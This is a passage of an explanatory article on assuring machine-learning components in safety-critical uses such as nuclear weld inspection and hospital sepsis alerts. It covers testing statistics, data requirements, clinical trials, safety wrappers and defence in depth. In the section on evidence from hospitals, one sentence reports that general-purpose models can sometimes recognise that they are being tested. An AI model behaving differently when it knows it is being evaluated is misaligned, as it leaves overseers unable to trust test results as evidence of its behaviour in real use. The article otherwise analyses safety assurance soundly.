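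Pai's calculation also leaves out false alarms, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the requirements too lenient. If five detections were enough to confirm a sign, the network could miss nearly 18% of images, but a few mistaken detections would also be more likely to trigger a warning. The calculation also assumes that the camera works, that nothing in view resembles the sign, and that the miss rate stays constant, but drift would change that rate.

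Requirements for the invented sepsis alert should also cover false alarms. At 80% sensitivity, the alert would detect 2,400 of the 3,000 cases a year and miss 600. If it also wrongly flagged 10% of the 47,000 other admissions, it would raise 4,700 false alerts. Only about one in three of its 7,100 alerts would be right. Staff would get about 19 alerts a day, 13 of them false.

The maker could lower the score at which the model raises an alert. Suppose this increased sensitivity to 90% but doubled the false alerts to 9,400. The model would miss 300 fewer patients but raise nearly 16 extra false alerts for each additional patient it caught, and fewer than one alert in four would be right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how staff respond and on how many of the missed patients nurses would find on their rounds. If nurses found three in four in time, 150 of the original 600 would still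 go unnoticed.

The requirement should also set a deadline for the alert, because one that appears after a doctor has ordered antibiotics could count towards the 80% without helping anyone.

### Specifying data or taking what exists

A target is of little use if the training data cannot produce a model that meets it. According to the National Academies, safety engineers specify what data they need and how good the data must be, while most work in machine learning assumes that somebody has already collected them. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the study committee, says in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business. He wants developers to collect data that cover the conditions in which the system will work.

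George Pappas, who chaired the committee, also says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems want an error rate of one in a billion. The gap is not always that wide, because a whole system can be far more reliable than its model if the errors don't occur together, as Pai's example shows. The committee's point about averages is harder to address. Machine-learning researchers usually measure how well a model does on average, while safety engineers worry about its worst performance where the danger is greatest.

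Hospital records are collected for other purposes, so they often lack values that a model needs. Hawkins and colleagues cite missing-data rates of 30 to 80% in clinical data. In one of their examples, developers of a model that predicts heart disease fill in missing blood pressures with estimates based on age. Doing the same in a sepsis alert could be dangerous. If a patient's blood pressure had collapsed but nobody had measured it, the model would receive a value typical of people that age and lose one of the signs it uses to detect sepsis.

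AMLAS asks developers to specify four properties of their data. For the two invented cases, the specification might begin like this:

| | Weld reader | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevance:** the data match the place of use | Scans from the same types of scanner and alloy | Records from hospitals with similar patients, tests and equipment |
| **Completeness:** they cover the range of conditions | Every alloy, weld thickness and kind of flaw, including noisy scans | Night shifts, late blood results, patients on drugs that lower fever |
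| **Accuracy:** the measurements and labels are right | Flaws confirmed by a second method, or by cutting the weld open | Cases that several doctors agree on, with the time of onset |
| **Balance:** each kind of case appears often enough | Enough flawed welds, although nearly all real welds are sound | Enough cases from each group of patients |

Accurate labels can matter as much as the choice of model. Hawkins and colleagues describe a case in which three eye specialists labelled retinal images. When developers replaced the majority vote with labels that the specialists had agreed on together, the same model made 30% fewer errors. If the weld reader's labels came only from inspectors' readings of the scans, it would learn to overlook the flaws that inspectors overlook, and its misses would no longer be independent of theirs.

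Strict completeness soon becomes impossible. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a model that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They expect developers to find the combinations with no data and explain why these gaps do not make the system unsafe. For the weld reader, four alloys, three kinds of flaw and three scanners already make 36 combinations. All the flaws the site would see in 20 years would give fewer than three examples of each.

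The developers would therefore need flaws from other sites, test pieces with deliberately made flaws, or simulated scans. AMLAS permits such substitutes if developers record why they are close enough to the real thing. Developers need to justify this carefully for welds, because an artificial flaw may be easier to see than a natural crack. The National Academies conclude that engineers still need better tools for specifying data and collecting data that match the specification, so the four properties are a useful checklist but leave most of the work to be done.

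### Operating conditions and dangerous averages

When the data cannot cover every condition, the developers can restrict the conditions in which the model operates. Pappas says that safety engineers usually do this, whereas machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere. The licensee could easily restrict the weld reader by approving it only for named scanners and alloys, and inspectors would read all other scans unaided. A hospital can't choose its patients this way. If the developers trained the sepsis alert only on adults, it should display "not assessed" for a child, because a nurse could take a missing alert to mean that the child doesn't have sepsis.

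Within the permitted conditions, a model can perform well on average but hardly work for one group. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model from the AI company DeepMind that predicts acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too. An overall score on similar data would mostly reflect how well it works for men.

Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 sepsis patients take drugs that lower fever, and that the invented alert relies heavily on temperature. It detects 2,295 (85%) of the other 2,700 cases but only 105 (35%) of these 300. The total is 2,400, so the alert exactly meets its 80% target while missing 195 of the 300 patients on these drugs. At a hospital where such patients made up a fifth of the cases, the same model's sensitivity would be 75%.

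An average also treats all misses alike. A model that detects 90% of weld flaws might miss only shallow ones, or it might miss the deepest. The National Academies propose that developers divide test data into scenarios, each with an estimate of how severe the harm could be. A model would then have to keep the risk below a set limit across a range of possible mixes of scenarios, and couldn't make up for a dangerous one by doing well on the rest.

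For the sepsis alert, a simpler version would be a minimum sensitivity for every group of patients that the hospital has reason to think is different. But the groups become small. With five cases a year in pregnant women, for example, the hospital would need decades to find out whether the alert met its minimum for them. Until it had enough cases from elsewhere, it would be safer to exclude pregnant women from the alert's stated use and tell the nurses that it does not cover them.

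## Testing the model and what the results can prove

The licensee with the hypothetical weld reader wants a sensitivity of 90%. Engineers have to test this by giving the model scans of flawed welds and counting how many flaws it finds. But CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC claim that no method can quantify an AI component's failure probability, which seems to rule out measuring sensitivity this way. They add that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety.

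The claim about failure probability is too strong if taken literally. Testers can count failures in any system, even one whose workings nobody understands, and statisticians have long known how to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from that count. But the limit is often much weaker than a plant needs, and it rests on assumptions that are harder to justify for learned models.

### What a run of successes shows

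Let p be the chance that the model misses a flaw. It finds each flaw with probability 1 − p, so if the tests are independent, it finds n flaws in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that misses 1 flaw in 10 would find 29 in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, which is just under 5%. An engineer who sees 29 straight detections can therefore reject a miss rate of 10% or more at the usual 95% confidence level. The general condition is:

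(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small. Claiming a p ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many tests.

| Miss rate to rule out | Straight detections needed | Time for the weld site to have that many flaws | Time for the hospitals to have that many sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | About 6 years | 3 to 4 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 60 years | About 5 weeks |
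| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 6,000 years | About 10 years |

The 95% means that a model with a miss rate of 10% or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the miss rate has a 95% chance of being below 10%.

A good model can easily fail the test. If the weld reader missed 1 flaw in 20, half the allowed rate, it would still have only a 23% chance of getting through 29 flaws without a miss. The engineers could allow one miss, but they would have to decide that in advance and test on 46 flaws, which would take the site nine years.

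The hypothetical sepsis alert needs a different calculation because nobody expects it to find every case. If it detected 2,400 of 3,000 cases in its first year, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 78.6% to 81.4%, which is precise enough for most decisions about the alert.

### How far testing can go

Two papers from 1993 worked out what this arithmetic means for the most dangerous systems. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. If the software processes K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is:

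P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ

At ten inputs a second, p can be no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵. At that limit, testers running one copy of the software would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Fixing each bug as it appears does not make the method workable. Butler and Finelli used failure data from a real program to project how its reliability would improve. They estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

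Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance, for that observer, that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To establish an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would have to be tested for a billion hours without failing.

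Both papers were about conventional software, but their calculations treat the program as a closed box, so they apply equally to a learned model. Nuclear targets can be just as far beyond what testing can show. For protective functions, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when the plant needs it. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the pair's earlier paper, reports that the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a probability of 1 in 10 million. The proposed UK version of the EPR reactor needed 1 in a billion. Supporting even the Sizewell B figure by testing would take about 30 million straight successes.

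They also object to readers who took their first paper to set a fixed ceiling, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can demonstrate. How far testing can go depends on the system and on how many tests someone can pay for. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, a system that receives one input a day would need only about 16 months of testing to reach the flight-software target if testers could run each test in a tenth of a second. The weld reader can also be tested quickly, since a computer can process a stored scan in seconds, but there are too few flawed welds to test it on.

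The regulators' statement is therefore about right for a model that shuts down a reactor and wrong for one that is allowed to miss 1 flaw in 10. Their paper does not make this distinction, which matters because most models plants are now considering have modest targets.

### Assumptions that learned models strain

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, that the model stays the same, and that somebody knows the right answer to each test.

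Tests are not independent when they have something in common. If all 29 flaws were similar cracks in one block of steel, finding the first would make finding the other 28 very likely, and the engineers would learn little more from all 29 than from a handful. Conventional software has this problem too, because inputs that trigger a fault often come in clusters. The problem is worse for a learned model, because nobody can say in advance which scans it will treat as similar.

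Test cases also have to come from the conditions in which the model will be used. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on its setting, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. A learned model's dependence on its training data makes this harder, so the licensee might want a separate result for each of the site's four alloys. That would take 4 × 29 = 116 flaws, or 23 years. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a component's failure probability separately for each situation and updating the estimates as test and field results arrive. This partly answers the regulators, but dividing the data leaves fewer tests in each group.

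The third assumption is that the model does not change. Six years of field data support a claim about the weld reader only if nobody retrains it during that time. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC add that many AI systems adapt to new data while in use, which can quickly make earlier test results obsolete.

Field data on welds also leave out any flaw that both the model and the inspector miss, because the site learns about a flaw only when somebody finds it. A run of 29 detections may therefore include several uncounted misses. Hospitals have a milder version of this problem, because a patient with untreated sepsis usually becomes sicker and the diagnosis then appears in the record.

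### Starting from what engineers already believe

Engineers may have evidence besides test results, such as knowing that a careful team built the model or that a similar one has worked well elsewhere. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor first states how likely each possible failure rate seems (the prior distribution), then updates these probabilities using the results.

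The result of a Bayesian analysis depends on the prior, and few people can honestly say how likely they consider every failure rate from zero to one. With a conservative Bayesian method, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior least favourable to the system among those that fit these beliefs.

Suppose an assessor is 75% sure, before any tests, that the weld reader misses no more than 1 flaw in 100, and wants to be 95% sure that it misses no more than 1 in 10. The least favourable prior puts the 75% at a miss rate of exactly 1%. It puts the other 25% just above 10%, where an unacceptable model has the best chance of passing. After n straight detections, the assessor's confidence is:

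0.75 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.9ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 20 detections, which would take the site four years instead of six. If the assessor had been only 25% sure at the start, reaching 95% would take 43 detections, or almost nine years. Because the initial belief can change the testing time by years, it needs good evidence behind it. Such evidence is scarce for a new kind of model. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even when a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five successes.

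Conservative assumptions can increase the number of tests a program needs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many tests it takes to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure. If the assessor keeps those beliefs but specifies them only for three broad ranges of failure rate, the number can rise to 46,861. If one test fails, the two figures rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

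Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt that the tests were independent. They found that confidence in the software rose with each success at first but eventually began to fall. A very long run without failures can mean that the software is good, but it can also mean that the tests are too easy or that the people checking the answers are missing failures.

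The fall disappears if the assessor has reason to believe the software may be perfect. Salako and Zhao's example is a reactor protection system simple enough that an assessor could be 70% confident it contains no faults. They do not extend this to self-driving cars, because those rely on machine learning, which nobody expects to be perfect. The weld reader and the sepsis alert would be excluded for the same reason.

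### Artificial flaws and simulated plants

Workshops can make more flawed welds by cutting notches into steel or growing cracks in test blocks, but this is slow and expensive. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) describes a cheaper method. Engineers scan a real or manufactured flaw, subtract the signal of unflawed metal nearby, and insert the remaining signal at other places in other scans. They can also shrink the signal to imitate a smaller flaw. A few flaws are enough to make thousands of images, and the engineers know the correct answer for each.

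In *The Effect of Different Flaw Data to Machine Learning Powered Ultrasonic Inspection* (2021), Koskinen, Virkkunen and colleagues started with one section of pipe containing five cracks, from 2 to 26 millimetres in size, and one 6-millimetre notch. From these six flaws they made about 7,000 images, roughly half of them showing a flaw. They trained copies of a neural network on different selections of these images and tested each copy on flaws that were not in its training data.

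A network trained on all six kinds of flaw found every flaw and raised no false alarms. One trained only on the smallest cracks also did well on larger ones. A network trained only on the 6-millimetre crack kept missing the notch of the same size, but one trained only on the notch did much better. Networks trained on flaws from a simple computer simulation did worst. One of them raised 131 false alarms and missed some flaws of every type, including the largest.

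The failure with simulated flaws shows that a model can learn the wrong thing from a flaw that looks plausible to a person. It does not show that simulation fails in general, because the researchers deliberately kept theirs simple. An early version of their network also memorised the background pattern of the one weld they had scanned, so they cropped the images to prevent this.

Artificial flaws can also make a test appear larger than it is. One of the study's test sets contained more than 500 images of the same 17-millimetre crack, varied in position and strength. If the invented weld reader found all 500, that would be good evidence that it can find that crack against many backgrounds, but very little evidence about other cracks. Putting n = 500 into the formula would give a miss rate below 0.6%, which would not be credible for flaws in general.

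*Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), from Europe's nuclear inspection network, ENIQ, turns these lessons into a procedure. It recommends that developers freeze the model, so that it no longer learns, before an independent body tests it on data the developers have never seen. The test should include especially difficult flaws, which for a learned model may be kinds that were rare in its training data. The body may require the model to find every flaw above a set size. ENIQ expects developers to use simulated or altered scans but asks them to justify doing so.

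ENIQ wants a model to be qualified even if an inspector reads every scan first and the model only provides a second opinion, because its answers may still influence the inspector. It also suggests monitoring false alarms closely. Since nearly all welds are sound, a model that starts to receive unfamiliar data has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a flaw, so a rise in false alarms may be the first sign of a problem. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, reports that the outlook for qualifying AI-assisted analysis is positive, based on a field trial.

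Models that predict how a reactor behaves can learn from simulations of thousands of accident sequences that no plant has ever had. They also learn any errors in the physics program that produced those simulations. For example, some fuel simulations do not fully reproduce the sudden release of gas from fuel when the power changes. A model trained and tested on such a simulation could score perfectly and still make wrong predictions about the real reactor.

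### Models that estimate their own uncertainty

Another approach is to attach an estimate of uncertainty to each of the model's answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025), Wu, Moloko and colleagues, one of whom works at the NRC, review how nuclear engineers do this. They trace the uncertainty in a model's predictions to five sources: noisy data, gaps in the data, use outside the range of the training data, a badly chosen model, and chance events during training. Engineers can rarely separate these, so they usually estimate the total.

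The methods they review include:

- **Deep ensembles:** engineers train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their answers differ.
- **Monte Carlo dropout:** they run one network many times with random parts switched off and measure the spread.
- **Bayesian neural networks:** each number inside the network is a range of likely values instead of a single value.
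- **Gaussian processes:** this is a different type of model, which produces an estimate and a margin of error together. The margin grows away from the training data.

When Wu and colleagues compared the first three methods on simulated reactor data, including data on the release of gas from fuel, the methods gave different margins of error for the same predictions. Each also tended to need its own network design and settings to work well. An engineer could therefore widen or narrow the margin by changing the method, which is a serious problem if a regulator is supposed to rely on it. An international benchmark may help, as its second phase is to include uncertainty. The first phase, on predicting the heat at which cooling of the fuel suddenly worsens, drew 47 entries from 30 institutions.

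Even a good estimate of this kind is not a failure probability. It is probably most useful for deciding which cases a person should check. If five versions of the weld reader disagreed about a scan, the software could send the scan to an inspector. But if all five had learned from the same data to treat a scanner's streak as a sign of a flaw, they would all give the same wrong answer.

### Proofs and looking inside the model

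Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has some property for every input in a defined range, which no number of tests can do. For a neural network, an engineer might prove that changing the brightness of a particular scan by less than 1% would never alter the model's answer, or that the model's output always stays within set limits.

Proving that the weld reader finds cracks is harder, because the proof would need a mathematical definition of how every crack appears in a scan. Engineers who had that definition would have little need for a learned model. Littlewood and Strigini described the general problem in 1993. Proofs can contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to reduce these. A proof is also about a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

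Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. They think such an understanding is currently infeasible for learned models, and they consider proposals for AI with guaranteed safety speculative.

Interpretability research tries to provide some of that understanding by studying what happens inside a network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) trained a small language model on questions about boiling water reactors. The training raised the model's score on BLEU, a measure of how closely its wording matches a reference answer, from 0.027 to 0.150. Lee identified six neurons in one layer whose activity had changed most, and switching off all six lowered the score to 0.139.

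Lee presents this as a step towards tracing expertise to parts of a network that people can check. The effect was statistically significant, but about nine-tenths of the improvement remained when the neurons were switched off, so most of what the model had learned must be elsewhere. Lee also acknowledges that BLEU does not measure whether an answer is true. The experiment falls far short of evidence that a nuclear regulator could use to accept a model.

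Interpretability is more useful for finding particular faults. Koskinen and colleagues mention a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and they recommend tools that highlight the parts of an image that affected a decision. Such a tool might show that the weld reader was responding to the streak, but finding nothing suspicious would be weak evidence that the model was sound.

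### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals see enough patients to measure a model's performance directly, and the strength of the evidence depends mainly on how closely a study resembles the care patients will receive. The weakest common evidence is a retrospective test, in which the maker runs the model on old records, often from the hospitals that supplied its training data. External validation, in which independent researchers test the model elsewhere, is stronger. The strongest is a randomised trial, which compares patients whose care involves the model with similar patients whose care does not. Studies using simulated cases are hard to rank. They allow a fair comparison between doctors and software but involve no patients, so they are weaker evidence about care than a good external validation.

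The Epic sepsis model shows how much can change between the first two stages. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health record software, developed the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

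*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that hundreds of hospitals were using. Across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, the model had an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert level studied, it missed 1,709 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It would have raised an alert for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of the patients flagged had sepsis. With the same sensitivity, the invented sepsis alert would miss about 2,000 patients a year instead of 600.

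Wong and colleagues also measured what the model added to ordinary care. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, or 7% of all cases. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found that the Epic model did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy came from records of what doctors were already doing.

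In 2022 Epic reworked the model, made it less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. The Michigan figures do not apply to the new version. A good result at one hospital is also weak evidence about another, since each may now have a model trained on different data.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system it describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

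The choice of comparison affects the result. In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, the doctors could not look anything up and got only about 20% of the journal's cases right. That version also used a second language model to answer questions about the patient, which invented plausible test results when the published case had none. The new results are strong evidence that the system can reason from accurate information to a diagnosis. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform on a ward where patients forget their symptoms and blood samples go missing. General-purpose models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests a less reliable guide to their behaviour in use.

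The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in real care by randomly assigning about 106,000 women attending breast screening to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, the AI scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one radiologist read the rest. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

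Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group (80.5%) and 262 of 355 in the control group (73.8%), with similar rates of false alarms. The remaining cancers were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. They are the closest available count of the cancers that screening misses, and counting them required a two-year wait. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group had 1.76.

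The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they succeeded by a small margin. The trial therefore supports using the software to save radiologists' time without making screening much worse. It does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although the higher detection rate makes that plausible. The trial also tested only one product, used by experienced radiologists in one country's screening programme.

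No nuclear site could run a comparable trial of a weld reader. MASAI's two groups had a total of 775 cancers. At five flaws a year, the invented site would need 155 years to collect that many flaws.

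## Building independent protection around the model

Tests can show that a model probably misses fewer than 1 flaw in 10, but not that it fails less than once in 10 million demands. A plant that needs that higher reliability has to get it from the equipment around the model. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest running the simplest possible technology alongside the AI, so that unforeseen failures cannot cause harm. Engineers know how simple equipment fails, and existing nuclear standards apply to it in full.

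Suppose a learned model controls a reactor and lets it leave its safe range ten times a year. Each time, a conventional system has to shut the reactor down, and that system fails once in 10,000 demands. The model and the shutdown system would then both fail about once in 1,000 years, as long as no single cause makes both fail. Engineers can make this estimate without a precise failure probability for the model, because they can count roughly how often the shutdown system is needed.

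### Limits and overrides

The simplest protection is a fixed limit on the model's output. A conventional program between the model and the equipment blocks any command outside a range that engineers have shown to be safe. If every command in that range is safe, the plant can rely on the program, whatever the model does. But the safe range may depend on the state of the plant. Opening a valve to 60% could be harmless at low pressure and dangerous at high pressure, so the program would also need a working pressure sensor.

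Some automated insulin delivery systems use a limit of this kind. A sensor measures the patient's blood glucose, a program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low, so these systems cap the amount still active in the body. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints for a Hybrid Artificial Pancreas* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate safety layer that enforces the cap, and proposes rules that adjust it through the day. The rules for fasting differ from those for the hours after a meal, because a cap that is safe overnight could be too low after dinner.

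Researchers have started to replace the program that calculates insulin doses with a neural network. The 2026 review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in which six adults used such a network for a week. In 99% of its commands, the dose was within 0.032 units of what the original program would have given, and the two never differed when glucose was low. In another small trial, reported in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, patients' glucose was in the target range 86.1% of the time with a network and 87.5% with the conventional program. Trials this small would probably not reveal a rare, large error. A cap on doses would limit the harm from an overdose but would not protect a patient who received too little insulin.

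A separate system can also take control away from the model. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system detects when the drone leaves, and a conventional guidance system steers it back. Neither needs information about the AI's goal. But overrides can also cause problems. A self-driving car's main system might correctly identify a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while a simpler emergency system detects an obstruction and brakes hard. Designers therefore have to develop the layers together.

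The licensee with the hypothetical weld reader could use both methods. A fixed rule could send every echo above a set strength to the inspector, whatever the model's output. The software could also let the model add welds to the inspector's list but never remove any. Neither method would catch a faint flaw that the model and the inspector both miss.

### A safety wrapper for an inspection robot

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, designed an override for an illustrative robot that patrols a nuclear storage facility. The robot visits four points in a fixed order and measures the radiation at each. A program called the safety wrapper intercepts every command from the navigation software or a human operator, then forwards or blocks it. The wrapper has three modes:

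| Mode | When it applies | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|---|
| **Patrol** | Radiation is normal | Lets the robot move at full speed and accepts commands |
| **Caution** | Radiation passes a first threshold | Slows the robot on its planned route and ignores new commands |
| **Emergency Retrieval** | Radiation passes a second, higher threshold | Stops the robot until someone recovers it, and ignores commands |

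The researchers used a model checker, a tool that examines every state a formal description of a program can reach. The wrapper has only 209 states, so the tool could check them all. The researchers proved that the wrapper never gets stuck and that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. They also verified that each radiation reading leads to the right speed, and that no operator command gets through in the two restricted modes.

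These proofs assume the radiation reading is correct. If the sensor reads too low, the wrapper will follow its rules and still let the robot drive on. In a second analysis, Abeywickrama and colleagues calculated how likely various outcomes were, but they had to assume the underlying probabilities. One was a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, which comes to about 4% over four moves (1 − 0.99⁴).

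A proof also covers only what its formula states. The paper presents one formula in the second analysis as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. As written, the formula requires every mission to encounter such radiation, but most missions never would under the assumed probabilities. This mistake is easy to make, but it does little harm here because the other proofs cover the link between readings and speed.

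The study leaves learned components to future work. Its proofs about blocked commands should still hold when those components are added, because the proofs cover any command the wrapper might receive. The emergency mode may need more thought, because it leaves the robot in the most radioactive place it has found and prevents an operator from driving it out. A worker may then have to go in and fetch it.

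### Layers and common causes

Defence in depth puts several such protections in a row. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, a nuclear plant usually has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that intervenes to keep the plant within safe bounds while it continues to run, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest reliability target, but the limitation system reduces how often it has to act. If the limitation system dealt with nine of the ten excursions a year in the earlier example, the shutdown system would have to act once a year, and the expected time between dangerous failures would rise from 1,000 years to 10,000.

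Layered protection works only if the layers do not share a weakness. Suppose the model and the shutdown system use the same pressure sensor, and the sensor sticks at a low reading. The model lets the pressure rise, and the shutdown system does not activate because it gets the same false reading. Nuclear engineers reduce this risk by giving each layer its own sensors, cables and power supply, and by using different kinds of equipment. They also isolate the layers. A one-way link, for example, can let a model receive plant data without being able to send anything back, so its errors cannot spread to the protection system.

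Using two different learned models gives weaker protection than their individual failure rates suggest. If each failed once in 10,000 demands, multiplying the probabilities would give one joint failure in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation simplistic because some situations are hard for any model to interpret, so both models can fail together.

Different sensors are not enough either if they all feed one poorly designed program. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or another object, and never correctly predicted her path. Developers now combine sensors in better ways, though Bloomfield and Rushby report that nobody knows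 how to give strong assurance for those methods.

Using copies of one model at many sites creates a common-cause failure on a larger scale. Suppose 20 sites use the weld reader and have a combined 100 real flaws a year. If the model cannot recognise one kind of crack, it will miss that crack at all 20 sites, and checking its results with a second copy would not help. If the sites used several different models, one might detect the crack, and that site could warn the others. A faulty update could also reach every site in the same week. But by pooling their results, the 20 sites would encounter 29 flaws in about 15 weeks, compared with about six years for a single site, so they could discover a problem much sooner.

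### When the model and the inspector miss the same flaw

The licensee's target of one joint miss in 100 flaws, or one every 20 years, assumed that the model and the inspector each miss 1 in 10, independently of each other. With miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between their misses, the probability that both miss a flaw is:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent. If the two miss rates are equal, a correlation of 1 means the model and the inspector always miss the same flaws. With a correlation of 0.3, the probability that both miss a flaw is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037. At five flaws a year, both would miss one about every five years instead of every 20. The inspector would miss 37% of the flaws that the model missed, compared with 10% of all flaws.

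To get the rate at which both miss a flaw back to 1 in 100 at the same correlation, each could miss only about 3%, so the model's target sensitivity would rise from 90% to 97%. Showing that the model met this target would take 95 detections in a row, or 19 years' worth of flaws at this site.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the licensee would struggle to measure the real value. In a test with 100 flaws, an average of one flaw would get past both if their misses were independent, and about four would if the correlation were 0.3. Chance could easily hide that difference. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to prove that two systems fail independently, although engineers can gain modest confidence that they do and can sometimes detect that they don't.

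It is easier to remove some likely causes of correlation. Training labels could come from welds that had been cut open, and inspectors could record their own findings before seeing the model's. The licensee could also X-ray some welds, since a crack that returns a faint echo may be clearer on an X-ray. If every inspection missed a crack, a leak detector might still reveal it before the weld broke.

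### Several small models in place of one

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also advise developers to consider dividing a large model into modules with separate jobs. In the hypothetical weld reader, one module could check the quality of the scan, a second could locate the weld, and a third could look for flaws. If the system missed a flaw, engineers could find the module responsible much more easily than they could trace the error within a single large model, and they could repair that module without changing the others.

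However, the modules' errors add up. If each of the three handled 97% of flawed welds correctly and their errors were independent, the whole chain would get about 91% right, barely above the original target. People are also tempted to reuse modules in places where the old test results might not apply. The regulators give the example of a plant that might want to take a fire-detection model from an auxiliary building and install it in a room with safety equipment.

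### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A model will usually compute an answer for any input in the right format, even a scan of an alloy that was not in its training data. Developers can add a check that rejects unfamiliar inputs, but a good one is hard to build. Many checks rely on the model itself. Some measure how uncertain its answer is, and others measure how far its internal numbers are from those the training data produced.

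Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither one measures unfamiliarity. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard check could pick out pictures of dogs. The area under the curve was 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned the features that would have helped. Larger models did not remove the underlying problem. The weld reader could fail in the same way, since training a model to separate cracks from sound metal does not necessarily teach it what makes a new alloy different.

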